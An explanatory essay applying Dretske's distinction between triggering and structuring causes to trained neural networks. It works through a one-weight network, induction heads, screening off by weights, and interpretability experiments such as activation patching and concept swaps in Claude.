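# Structuring and Triggering Causes in Explaining a Trained Network's Behavior

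## Two ways to ask why a network gave an output

In the philosophy of action, a triggering cause is the event that sets off a process at a particular moment. A structuring cause is whatever happened earlier that made the system respond to that trigger in that way. The American philosopher Fred Dretske drew this distinction in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) to explain why people and animals do what they do. It also fits artificial neural networks, which are programs whose responses depend on a large set of numbers. Developers get these numbers by training the program on examples instead of writing them by hand.

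Suppose someone gives a language model, a network that continues text, the words "I like my coffee with cream and", and the model continues with "sugar". One explanation is that those words set off a calculation inside the model that gave "sugar" a higher probability than any other continuation. Another is that training on a great deal of text about coffee, cream and sugar left the model disposed to continue such sentences this way. Both explanations can be true, and both name causes, but someone could know either one in detail without knowing the other.

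Researchers who study the insides of networks mostly look at the calculation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, characterises most of the work as treating a trained model as static, although the model is the product of a learning process. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate the question "why did a model do X on Y input" from the question "why did the model develop this behavior?" They think the second question is more scientific, because an account of the training process applies to every model the process produces, not just one. That is a reason to study training, but it doesn't settle whether training explains why a network produced the word "sugar". Opinions divide on whether a system's learning history explains its behavior, its present state fully explains it, or history and present state answer separate questions.

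### The thermostat

Dretske's stock example is a thermostat. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) describes the one in his own house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause of the thermostat's turning on the heater, but it does not explain why the heater came on rather than the washing machine. The structuring cause, which does explain this, is the earlier movements by which the installer connected the thermostat to the heater.

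Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe a friend's garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat on the wall, the bent strip closes a circuit, and current runs to the door's motor. A visitor who knew every one of these steps would still want to know why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as a joke. Each of these explanations concerns an earlier time, and more detail about the strip and the current would not reveal which is true.

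The distinction depends on Dretske's claim that a behavior is a process in which something inside a system causes a movement, such as an arm going up, rather than the movement itself. He wrote C for the internal state and M for the movement, so the behavior is C's causing M, and M is only its output. Lockery and Stich illustrate this with a rat that presses a lever. If an experimenter takes hold of the rat's paw and moves it, the movement is not part of the rat's behavior, because its salient cause is outside the rat. Ludwig finds the same difference in ordinary grammar. "Why did my arm move?" is about an event, whereas "Why did I move my arm?" seems to be about a causal process that ends in that event.

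If behavior is a process of this kind, one can ask what brought about C on this occasion, and also why C leads to M and not to some other movement. The triggering cause answers the first question, and the structuring cause answers the second. Dretske also had a human example, which Bij de Weg quotes and criticises in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*. A duke called Clyde stands up when the queen enters the room. He stands up at that moment because she has just come in. He responds by standing up, and not in some other way, because he means it as a gesture of respect.

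Bij de Weg thinks the duke and the thermostat are less alike than Dretske supposed. The temperature has dropped whether or not any thermostat reacts, but a woman is a queen only because people keep treating her as one, and the duke helps to make her one by standing up. On this view, we understand the duke's standing up through his reasons, and reasons are not a kind of cause. The objection has some force against Dretske's account of people, but it doesn't apply to the thermostat. We can also ask what set off a network's output and what made the network respond that way without first deciding whether networks have reasons.

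Dretske was mainly concerned with how reasons explain behavior. If nerve signals are enough to get Clyde to his feet, his beliefs seem to play no part in explaining why he stands. Dretske replied that the nerve signals belong to the triggering explanation and that reasons explain as structuring causes, since on his account an internal state comes to be about something when learning gives it control over a movement because of what it indicates.

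### From training to output

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and puts the sums through a simple function. In a language model, the input numbers stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output numbers are probabilities, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, for what comes next. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. The network computes its intermediate results, called activations, afresh for each input, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

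In Dretske's terms, the activations are C, the output is M, and the model's behavior on this occasion is the process of the activations causing the output. If an operator deleted "sugar" from the screen and typed "honey", the new text would not be something the model had done, just as the paw's movement is not something the rat does when the experimenter moves the paw.

After the network computes probabilities for the next token, a separate step called sampling picks one token, usually at random, so a token with probability 0.6 is picked about six times in ten. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different text even with identical weights. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. When the network computes its fiftieth token, its input already includes the forty-nine it produced before.

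Nobody picks the weights individually. Trott's *How a model got its weights*, the source of the coffee sentence, explains the usual course of training to lay readers. The weights typically start random. The training program runs the network on real text and computes a measure of error called the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave "sugar" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave 0.9. The program then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process on more text. When the developers stop training, they keep the weights as they are, and in ordinary use a prompt does not change them.

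One study Trott recounts shows how training changes a network's response to a given input. Chang and colleagues (2024) measured the probabilities that small language models gave to strings of text at successive points in training. After about a thousand steps, the predictions were closest to those based only on how common each token is. Later they were closest to predictions that also take into account the preceding token, then the preceding two, three, and four tokens in turn. The strings were the same kind of trigger throughout, but the weights processing them had changed.

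A network's training history includes the data, their order, the objective (here, lowering the loss), every update, and the random choices made at the start. Trott also describes a comparison by Fehlauer and colleagues (2025) of models that received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The models' predictions grew alike early on, then diverged, and later slowly converged again. The smaller models showed less of this late convergence, or reached it more slowly. So an explanation of such a model's output that cited only its training text would leave out the starting weights, which also made a difference.

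*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) treats training as a dynamical system, a mathematical model of how something's state changes over time according to a rule. The weights are the state, the update algorithm is the rule, and the training data are the outside conditions. Together, the starting weights, the rule and the data (including any random choices about their order) determine the whole path the weights take during training.

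The causal chain behind an output then looks like this:

- training history → weights
- weights and input → activations
- activations, with a random draw where there is sampling → output

The training history is two steps further back than the activations and affects the output only through the weights, so some philosophers suspect that anyone who has the weights can ignore the history.

It matters in practice which part of the chain one changes. Biderman and colleagues recall that when DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, produced mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied because the model was receiving different triggers. The weights still connected "CEO" with white men, as a prompt without the added words would have shown. To change that connection, OpenAI would have had to change the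 weights, for instance by training the model further on other examples.

### The wiring and the person who did the wiring

Writers use "structuring cause" in different senses. For Ludwig it is the installer's past movements. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, it is the wiring that connects the thermostat to the furnace, and more generally the background conditions that allow the trigger to have its effect. Dretske left room for both readings. In a passage from his 1988 book that Bij de Weg quotes, the term covers the background conditions and also whatever earlier event or condition brought them about. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske 2004) defines structuring causes as the events that cause a triggering cause to produce its effect. But in its example of a computer mouse, moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's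 movement, and the structuring causes are "hardware and programming conditions", which sounds much more like the present state of the machine than like anything that happened to it.

This looseness does little harm with a thermostat, since hardly anyone cares whether the wire or the electrician counts as the structuring cause. With a trained network, it would hide the point in dispute. The weights exist now, and we can copy, inspect or edit them, but the training is over. Someone who thinks the present state explains everything and someone who thinks the history does could both say that the structuring cause explains the output, while disagreeing completely about what that cause is.

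The weights and the training that produced them need separate names. The weights are the *standing condition*, the lasting state that links a trigger to its effect, and training is the *structuring cause*, the earlier events that produced that state. This follows Dretske's 2004 definition but classifies the parts of his example differently. Moving the mouse is still the triggering cause, but the hardware and installed software are the standing condition, and the structuring cause is the work of the engineers who built the machine and wrote the software. Likewise, the wire from the thermostat to the furnace is a standing condition, and the electrician's work is the structuring cause.

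### A network with one weight

All of these parts are visible in a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has a single weight, w. It takes one number, x, multiplies it by w, and puts the product through the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. So:

output = sigmoid(w × x)

We can read the output as the probability that the network answers "yes". A product of 0 gives an output of 0.5, large positive products give outputs close to 1, and large negative products give outputs close to 0.

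Let w start at 0, and train the network on three identical examples, each with x = 1 and the correct answer 1, meaning "yes". The loss is −log(output), as in a language model. The derivative of the sigmoid is sigmoid × (1 − sigmoid), so the slope of the loss with respect to w works out as −(1 − output) × x. Training moves w against that slope, by an amount that the developer scales with a number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1 the update is:

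new w = old w + (1 − output) × x

The further the output is from 1, the larger the correction. To three decimals, the run goes as follows.

| Example | w before | Output for x = 1 | Correction | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.878 |
| 3 | 0.878 | 0.706 | 0.294 | 1.171 |

(The last row looks off by a thousandth because of rounding.) Training ends with w at 1.171. Someone then gives the network x = 1 again. The product is 1.171, and the output is 0.763. Before training, the same input gave 0.500.

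The triggering cause of the output 0.763 is the arrival of x = 1. The standing condition is the weight, w = 1.171. The structuring cause is the training, which started the weight at 0 and updated it three times on three examples. The network also has an activation, the product w × x, which equals the weight here because x is 1. If x is 2, the activation becomes 2.342 and the output 0.912, while the weight remains 1.171.

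One can vary the trigger and the history separately. With the same training, changing x from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.763 to 0.912. If the three training examples had instead carried the answer 0, or "no", the corrections would have had the same sizes and the opposite sign, w would have ended at −1.171, and the input x = 1 would have produced 0.237. With the same trigger, the network would then have leaned towards "no" instead of "yes". When w was 0, the trigger made no difference, because every x gave 0.5.

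If the network has to answer "yes" or "no" instead of reporting a probability, its answer also depends on a random draw. For example, the program might pick a number between 0 and 1 and answer "yes" when the number is below 0.763. The draw happens at the moment of the answer and is not part of the weight or the training, so it belongs with the input among the things that trigger this answer.

The three examples were identical, but they moved the weight by different amounts (0.500, 0.378 and 0.294) because each one changed the network before the next arrived. Ludwig points out that a structuring cause is also a triggering cause of the condition it leaves behind, so an event counts as one or the other only relative to a particular effect. The second example triggered a calculation and a correction in a network whose weight was 0.500 because of the first example. Relative to the weight's move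 from 0.500 to 0.878, then, the second example is the triggering cause and the first is the structuring cause. Relative to the later output of 0.763, both belong to the structuring cause.

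## The case that learning history explains behavior

Dretske's account of learning began as a defense of most people's view that their beliefs and desires explain what they do. Lockery and Stich illustrate this view with Fred, who walks from the living room to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. As with Clyde the duke, nerve signals are enough to move Fred's legs, but Dretske argued that the content of Fred's belief (what the belief is about) helps explain how Fred's brain came to be arranged so that such signals take him to the kitchen.

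An adult has learned too many things for anyone to see how learning history might explain behavior, so Dretske built his account from the case of a rat that learns one thing.

### The rat and the light

*Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) describes a rat living in a Skinner box, a cage in which an experimenter controls when the animal can earn food. When the experimenter closes a switch, a light comes on and a second switch connects a bar to a food dispenser. Pressing the bar produces a bit of food only when the light is on. After the usual training, a hungry rat presses the bar as soon as the light comes on.

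Dretske's explanation starts before the training, with what he called indication. Some state inside the rat, C, occurs when the light is on and would not have occurred otherwise. C therefore indicates the light, just as an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, whether or not anyone interprets the ring. One state can indicate several things. The same ring also indicates a rainy year if the tree stood in a dry place, and the rat's C also indicates that the experimenter has closed the switch. Indication depends on local conditions too. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor only in a neighborhood where animals don't press doorbells.

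At this stage C has no influence on whether the rat presses the bar. The rat sees the light and moves around the cage as usual. Eventually it happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food arrives. The food depended on both the press and the light. Over many repetitions, C gradually comes to cause pressing.

Lockery and Stich present Dretske's explanation of why C gained this control rather than another state inside the rat. If the reward had not depended on the light, the rat's indicator of the light would not have become connected to the movement. A state that indicated the temperature of the cage, for example, would not have helped the rat tell when pressing would bring a reward. So the fact that C indicated the light affected how the rat's brain developed. Dretske called this recruitment, meaning that learning gives an indicator control over a movement because of what it indicates.

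An engineer similarly connects a thermostat to a heater because its metal strip bends with the temperature. But the engineer's own beliefs and plans explain that connection, and those are what a theory of belief is supposed to account for. The experimenter arranges when the food comes, but nobody connects C to the movement in the rat's brain. That connection forms through the consequences of the rat's own pressing, which is why Dretske gave learning such a central place.

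Lockery and Stich also checked whether nervous systems contain anything like C and M. Neurobiologists had long known of nerve states that vary with what an animal sees or touches, and they knew that stimulating certain regions of the brain and spinal cord produces twitches, scratches and blinks. In 1989 they knew little about how the two become connected when an animal learns from the results of its own movements. They knew more about Pavlov's kind of learning, in which food follows a signal whatever the animal does. Lockery and Stich judged that Dretske's sketch fitted the biology quite well, though they thought it a poor model of human thought.

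### How an indicator becomes a belief

C cannot falsely indicate the light, because if C occurs without the light, it does not indicate the light on that occasion. Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief must allow for error, and Dretske's does so by appealing to functions. Once learning has recruited C because it indicates the light, indicating the light becomes C's function. C can fail to perform that function and still have it, just as a broken fuel gauge still has the function of showing how much fuel is in the tank.

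Suppose a blow to the trained rat's head sets off C in the dark, and the rat presses the bar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses blows to the head as an example of a cause that should not settle what a state means. Dretske could explain that the blow doesn't settle what C means because blows to the head had no part in C's recruitment. C still represents the light as being on, and this time it misrepresents.

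Dretske thought that a state that represents something needs little more to count as a belief. He borrowed from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong the idea that beliefs are "maps by means of which we steer". C represents the light and now steers the rat, so C is a belief, or at least what Dretske called a proto-belief. Critics doubt that C's function gives it one definite content, since C might instead represent the fact that pressing will bring food. They also doubt that the content affects behavior once learning is over.

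One of Stich's own examples shows how much history matters to what a state is about. A bird eats a monarch butterfly, finds it foul-tasting, and avoids monarchs afterwards. Stich assumes that another species, the viceroy, looks like the monarch but is not foul-tasting. Ritland and Brower (1991) found in feeding experiments that birds dislike viceroys too, but the argument needs only a second butterfly that birds can't tell from the monarch. If a bird learns to avoid these butterflies where there are no viceroys, the state that makes it do so indicates monarchs. If viceroys are plentiful there, a similar state indicates only that the butterfly is one or the other. The two birds might behave identically, and a scientist who examined only their brains might find no relevant difference, but on Dretske's account their states have different contents because the birds learned in different places.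 Stich used the case to challenge Dretske, since it is unclear what to say about a bird from somewhere with only a few viceroys, but the two clear cases still support Dretske's view that a state's content depends on how it was learned.

### Why food makes the difference

The light gets the rat to press only if the rat also wants food, and Dretske explained wanting through learning as well. In *Explaining Behavior*, a desire for food is an internal state, D, that makes food reinforcing. Food that follows a press strengthens the tendency to press when the rat is hungry and does little when the rat is full. D is a desire for food, rather than for exercise or the sound of the dispenser, because food is what reinforces the rat's movements when the rat is in that state.

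Training therefore makes C and D joint causes of pressing. This also solves an old puzzle about purposes. The rat presses the bar to get food, but that food lies in the future and can't cause the press. The food it got earlier can explain why hunger and the light now lead to pressing.

We can ask why C occurred just before a single press, and why C leads to pressing. C occurred then because the light came on, and a physiologist could follow the process from the retina to the paw. This triggering explanation need not mention that C represents anything. But C might have led to grooming, or to nothing. It leads to pressing because it indicated the light and pressing in the light brought food. For Dretske, then, content explains why C causes M but not why C occurred.

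On Dretske's account, behavior is the process of an internal state C causing a movement M, so whatever explains why C causes M explains the behavior. This is the strongest argument that learning history explains behavior. Someone who treats learning as mere background and nerve signals as the real explanation is explaining why the rat's paw moved at a particular moment, not why the rat presses the bar.

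### The developmental question in AI research

Most AI researchers who prefer the historical question aren't trying to find a place for beliefs in a physical world, and their arguments would stand even if networks had no beliefs. Biderman and colleagues grant that asking why a model did X on input Y is useful, for instance to a company that has to vouch for a product. But the answers may not carry over to other models. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the mechanisms in language models through training and across model sizes. They found that the general mechanisms stayed much the same while the particular components that carried them out kept changing. A finding such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" may therefore hold only for one model at one time.

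Supporters of this view also point to prediction. Researchers can already forecast a language model's final loss from its size and the computing power available for training, and developers use these forecasts to plan training runs and notice problems. Some predictions about things other than loss have also succeeded. One group guessed, from how training works, that models would be more likely to memorize text they met later in training. The first experiments found no effect of order, but later ones with better methods found one. Nobody could have made this kind of guess by looking only at finished weights, because it is about the training process.

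Developers who understand the learning process can also intervene while it is happening. If a model has begun to memorize sensitive text, they can change the data before the memorization sets in. Chen and colleagues (2024) intervened in training as an experiment, after noticing that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure and that improvements in grammar follow. They manipulated when the representation appeared and confirmed that it helps cause the improvements.

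Biderman and colleagues complain that most work on circuits, the groups of components that together carry out a task, only describes what a trained network computes. As a warning, they cite selective neurons, units that each become active for one class of output, such as pictures of one kind of object. These neurons seemed a promising way to understand image-recognition networks because people could say what each one was for. But Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that they damage performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found that they are left over from an early phase of training. Researchers inspecting the finished network had identified a real feature but misjudged its importance.

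*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares the usual approach, interpreting a network after training, to studying the anatomy of an adult animal, and compares studying the training itself to embryology. An embryologist wants to know how a structure developed and which other structures it competed with and replaced.

These are good reasons to study training, but the program has so far achieved much less than it aims to. Biderman and colleagues mention that nobody knows what share of women a set of training images should contain for a generator to draw, say, half of all doctors as women. Setting the share to one half does not produce that result. Unlike Dretske's argument, theirs leaves open whether history explains any particular output.

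### Watching induction heads form

The induction head is the best-studied example of how a mechanism develops. An attention head is a part of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes a later one. An induction head is an attention head that helps the model continue repeated text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

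An induction head depends on another head, in an earlier layer, that copies some information about the previous token into each token's representation. If the text contains "cat sat", the representation of "sat" therefore includes the information that it followed "cat". When the model reaches a second "cat", the induction head uses this information to attend to "sat" and makes "sat" more probable as the next word. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that never appeared in the training data.

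Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed snapshots of 34 transformers saved at many points in training. To gauge how much a model uses what it has just read, they measured how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that, on a typical passage, the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. In large models the rise came perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the way through training, and it did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings.

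Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot pass information from one attention head to a later one, never developed them or made much use of context.

The change made some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues ran snapshots of a model on the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. During the window, the model got better at finishing the word "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", because it now gave more probability to a repeat of "Dursley".

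The timing of the two changes shows only a correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture so that a single head could use a token and its predecessor at once. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than before. They also removed induction heads from small trained models, and those built only from attention heads lost almost all of this ability. They could not do this with their largest models. They warn that something else, such as learning to combine layers at all, might have produced both the heads and the other improvements.

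Induction heads also look much like a case of recruitment. The mark on "sat" indicates which token came before it. According to Kendiukhov, heads that supply such marks develop first, and induction heads that use them develop later. If so, an indicator already existed and then gained control over the output because what it indicated helped to predict the next token. We know that the light mattered for the rat because the connection would not have formed if food had come regardless of the light. The matching experiment for a language model would change how much the training text repeats itself and test whether induction heads still form. Olsson and colleagues mostly changed the network and left the text alone, though a different dataset gave the same result in some small models. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examines which properties of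 natural language lead to induction heads, possibly by making copying useful for prediction.

Later work has complicated the early story. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, noted that researchers still knew relatively little about how varied these heads are and how they emerge. Other studies cited by Biderman and colleagues found that the ability to learn from context can fade later in training, and that models depend less on induction heads for a task once they have memorized it in their weights.

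*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked individual heads in three models with about a billion active weights each, using ten snapshots per model. The test sequences were random tokens containing a pair, A then B, and later a second A. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it paid at least fifty times as much attention to the B as it would if its attention were spread evenly. The overlap in the last column is the number of heads in both the first and final sets, divided by the number in either.

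| Model | Tokens in training | Induction heads first seen | Overlap of first and final heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion | about 6 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | about 10 billion | 0.33 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5,117 billion | by 20 billion, the first snapshot | 0.29 |

The ability appeared within the first 2 percent of training, in line with the 2022 result. Xu's snapshots are too far apart to confirm that the supporting heads came first, since in two of the models both kinds of head first appear in the same snapshot. But the set of heads responsible for the ability changed during training. At 20 billion tokens, OLMoE's two strongest induction heads gave the right token 165 and 156 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. By the end of training, those figures had fallen to 3 and 1, while another head had risen from 25 to 165. In OLMo no head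 dropped out, and the overlap is low only because other heads joined late.

Xu then removed groups of heads to see which still mattered. Some former induction heads had come to attend mostly to the first token of any text and no longer contributed to induction. Others had come to detect repeated tokens. They no longer passed the test for induction heads, but removing them still hurt the model's ability to continue repeated text, so the overlap figures somewhat overstate the turnover.

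Nobody could tell from OLMoE's final weights alone that two heads with no visible part in induction were once its strongest induction heads. But the same result complicates explanations of the model's present behavior that point to the moment when induction first appeared, since some of the heads that formed then no longer perform induction. A historical explanation of how OLMoE handles repeated text today must also cover the other five trillion tokens of training.

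## The case that the current state is enough

OLMoE's final weights and a passage of text are enough to calculate how the model will continue that passage. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the model changed during training, including anything about its earlier induction heads. People who think a network's present state fully explains its behavior can start their argument from this fact.

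### Screening off

One fact screens off an earlier fact when, once we know it, the earlier fact adds nothing to a prediction. In a trained network, the weights and the input screen off the training history. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a neural network as a deterministic function, meaning that the same weights and the same input always give the same probabilities. Randomness enters only afterwards, with sampling. With w for the weights, x for the input and h for the training history:

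probabilities = f(w, x)

output = a random draw from those probabilities

Here f is the calculation the network performs. Since h appears in neither line, it follows that:

P(output | w, x, h) = P(output | w, x)

So someone who knows the weights, the input and the whole training history will give each possible output the same probability as someone who knows only the weights and the input.

This holds only if w is the latest set of weights and x includes any hidden instructions the developer adds and any notes the software has saved from earlier conversations. Training still made a difference, since different training would usually have left different weights. But if someone runs the coffee prompt and finds that the model gives "sugar" a probability of 0.6, reading every sentence about coffee in the training data will not improve that forecast. Those sentences would help someone who didn't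 have the weights, which is why researchers can make predictions from facts about training.

In the one-weight network, training moved w from 0 to 1.171, and the input x = 1 then gave an output of 0.763. If we take an untrained copy and set w to 1.171 by hand, it also gives 0.763 for x = 1 and 0.912 for x = 2. It matches the trained network on every other input too, because the output depends only on w × x.

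Training on entirely different examples can also lead to the same weight. When the correct answer is 0, or "no", the loss is −log(1 − output), and the update becomes:

new w = old w − output × x

A second network also starts from w = 0 but trains on three examples with x = −1 and the answer "no". Its outputs are 0.500, 0.378 and 0.294. Because x is −1, the rule adds these amounts to w, which goes to 0.500, then 0.878, then 1.171, as it did in the original network. The second network has never received x = 1 or been trained to answer "yes", but it answers "yes" to x = 1 with probability 0.763. We could explain the original network's answer by saying that training had rewarded "yes" for that input. That explanation would be false of the second network, although the two are now identical.

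Computer scientists call a version of this forging. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines two datasets as forgeable for a given model if training on either could feasibly produce the same weights, up to a small error at each step. The idea comes from research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular data from a trained model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that forgeable datasets exist for the standard method of training on small batches of examples. An auditor therefore can't establish from the finished weights alone whether a developer removed someone's data, and has to check the training procedure as well.

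Exact matches are probably rare in large networks. Work cited in *The Measure of Deception* (2025) found that rounding errors grow during training and make exact replication infeasible. But the argument doesn't need exact matches to be common, because anyone can copy a file of weights or, if the network is small enough, type the weights in by hand.

*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that users and developers care about what a deployed model produces, not whose data went into it. For example, one image generator produced infringing pictures of SpongeBob even though its carefully selected, openly licensed training data contained none, so an investigator who checked only that data would have missed the problem.

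Screening off can't settle what explains an output, however, because it also applies later in the causal chain. Once we know the probabilities a network has computed, neither the prompt nor the weights help us predict the next token. Yet we still say the prompt helps explain why the model wrote "sugar". So someone who wants explanations to stop at the weights and the input needs another reason.

### The vending machine and the five-minute person

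One reason comes from Dretske himself, who compared beliefs to coins in a vending machine. In the encyclopedia entry *Mental Causation*, Gus puts a quarter into a machine. The coin is a quarter partly because it came from a United States mint, but the machine responds only to physical features such as shape, so a good counterfeit would get Gus the same drink. The machine's designers can ignore where coins come from because nearly everything with those features is a quarter. *It Is What You Think* quotes a similar remark Dretske made in 1990, that where a brick was made is irrelevant to why it broke a window.

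Dretske saw this as a problem. On his account of learning, a belief's content looks like the coin's origin, and so seems to play no causal role when someone acts. (Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, that a sufficient physical cause leaves no causal role for a distinct mental one, raises a related worry.) Dretske granted that a belief sets off a movement solely through its intrinsic makeup, and he used structuring causes to give content a different explanatory role. But one can also accept the comparison and its consequence, as Stich did in 1978 and 1983 when he concluded that content has no role in a psychology that aims to explain behavior.

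The comparison fits a network imperfectly. A network's input is the prompt, so the coin's origin corresponds most obviously to who typed the prompt and why. Training is more like building the machine, and the irrelevance of the coin's past doesn't show whether the machine's past is irrelevant too. The comparison works better inside the network, where a layer's output doesn't depend on how the activations it receives got their values, just as the machine's output doesn't depend on where the coin was minted. If an experimenter sets a layer's activations by hand to the values they would have had anyway, the later layers compute exactly the same results.

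Ludwig asks us to suppose you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for only five minutes. If this person opened a window, we would still explain that he wanted fresh air and thought opening the window would help. Dretske's account rules out this explanation, because no learning has given any of the person's internal states control over his movements. Ludwig concludes that when we ask for someone's reasons, we are not asking about their distant past.

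Some philosophers think that nobody could have thoughts after so short a life, because thoughts depend on a history of contact with the world. Ludwig answers that the person could have existed for thirty years instead of five minutes, as long as he did not acquire his dispositions in the way Dretske describes. Dretske's supporters could also object that the story assumes that such a person has beliefs, which is what it is meant to show. Ludwig replies that we find the case easy to imagine, and that this is some evidence against Dretske. He calls the case an intuition and rests his main criticism on other arguments. The case is better evidence about how we ordinarily explain actions, which seldom involves asking how someone learned to act that way, than about what beliefs are.

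### Changing the numbers in the middle

Ludwig's person is imaginary, but it is easy to make a network that has never learned anything. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set the weights of one by hand. It takes four numbers and compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Its output is positive if exactly one pair matches, and zero or negative otherwise. Two units in the first layer handle the first pair. One subtracts the second number from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and both turn negative results into zero, so both units are zero exactly when the numbers match. Two more units do the same for the other pair.

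Given the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the output is above zero because only the second pair matches. To test this explanation, we can replace the values of the first two units, 1 and 0, with 0 and 0, the values they would have had if the first two numbers matched. The output then falls to zero. Geiger and colleagues hold that explaining why something happened means identifying what made the difference to it and being able to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. Our explanation does both, and it omits no training history because this network was never trained.

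Nobody writes the weights of a language model by hand, and having all of them is not enough to understand the model. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a single enormous formula could in principle describe such a model completely, but would not alone explain any particular behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find it paradoxical that researchers can measure and alter every number in a network exactly and still not know how the network does what it does. The equation f(w, x) gives a prediction, but researchers still have to find the explanation. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, tries to do this by following the causes from input to output in terms people can understand.

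Its basic experiment, which researchers call activation patching, is the one we just performed on the four-number network. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and one word replaced by the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer in this context. If nothing changes, the information that distinguishes the prompts is somewhere else. Researchers repeat this across many layers, words and pairs of prompts.

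Researchers ablate a component by disabling it to see what the model can no longer do. They steer a model by adding a pattern associated with some concept to its activations and watching how the output changes. They also trace circuits by drawing graphs of the internal features that led to a given output. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests an automated way of labelling such graphs on 100 questions about capitals. Each question requires an unstated intermediate step, a US state in half of them and a country in the other half. The method found features for that step in 97 cases. Doubling the strength of these features made the correct answer more probable, and setting them to zero made it less probable.

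A single successful intervention is weak evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching shows that a component contributes under a particular set-up but does not reveal the model's whole algorithm, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats their advice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a higher standard for claims about circuits. Patching the circuit should restore the behavior, ablating it should destroy the behavior, and replacing it with a simpler circuit should preserve the behavior. These results should also hold on examples not used to find the circuit.

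### Replacing a spider with an ant

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the unstated steps in Claude's reasoning. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated a pattern of activation that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They could then measure how strongly the activations on a given prompt contain the pattern for "spider", for example, even if the word never appears.

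Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" is present in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns in the activations and changed nothing else, Claude's most probable answer became 6.

They repeated this on 50 factual prompts with a known unstated step, each time swapping in a different random item of the same kind. A swap counted as a success if the answer that fit the new item became the most probable.

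| Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

The "spider" pattern might have worked only because it already contained some of the pattern for "8". To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate items with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate items took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17 percent of its depth, as expected if Claude first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs.

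They also used another method to find the activations associated with each unstated step, and split these into the part that their token patterns could express and the rest. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation in these activations, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest changed the answer as intended on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when the researchers held the first part at its original value.

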